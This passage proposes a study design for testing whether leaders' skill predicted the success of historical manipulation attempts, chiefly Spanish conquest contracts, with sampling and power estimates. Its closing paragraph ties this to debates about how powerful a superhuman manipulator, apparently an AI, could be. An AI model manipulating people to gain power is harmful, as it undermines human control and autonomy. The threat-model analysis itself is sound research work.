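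To use historical cases fairly, researchers would need a list of manipulation attempts chosen without regard to how they ended. Records made before the outcome are the best place to start.

| Kind of attempt | Records made beforehand | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquests | Contracts between the Crown and expedition leaders | Unlicensed expeditions, such as Cortés's |
| Covert regime change | Documents approving each operation | Operations whose files are still secret |
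| Research on controlling behaviour | Budgets and project approvals | Results that someone destroyed |
| Revolts against dictatorships | A list of every dictatorship in every year | What people privately thought |

The Spanish contracts would be particularly useful. Grunberg explains that the Crown usually licensed a private leader, who supplied the money and men and bore the loss if the expedition failed. The archives should therefore include contracts with leaders who never conquered anything. Researchers could randomly sample the contracts, add unlicensed expeditions from shipping records, and decide what would count as success before looking up the results.

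They could then test whether skill made a difference. People who did not know the outcomes could rate each leader's experience and diplomatic ability from documents written before the expedition sailed. If 10% of the ordinary leaders and 30% of the most skilled succeeded, about 60 leaders in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The researchers would also have to account for the size of each expedition and the divisions among the people it attacked, since skilled leaders may have attracted more soldiers or chosen easier targets.

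People who expect superhuman manipulation to be very powerful should predict that success rises steeply with skill, even among leaders who faced similar conditions, while people who think circumstances matter far more should predict little difference. Neither result would be conclusive, since a steep rise might level off beyond the human range, and a superhuman manipulator might succeed with methods that no human has been clever enough to try. But either result would be more probable under one view than the other, and we can't say that of the story of Cortés alone.
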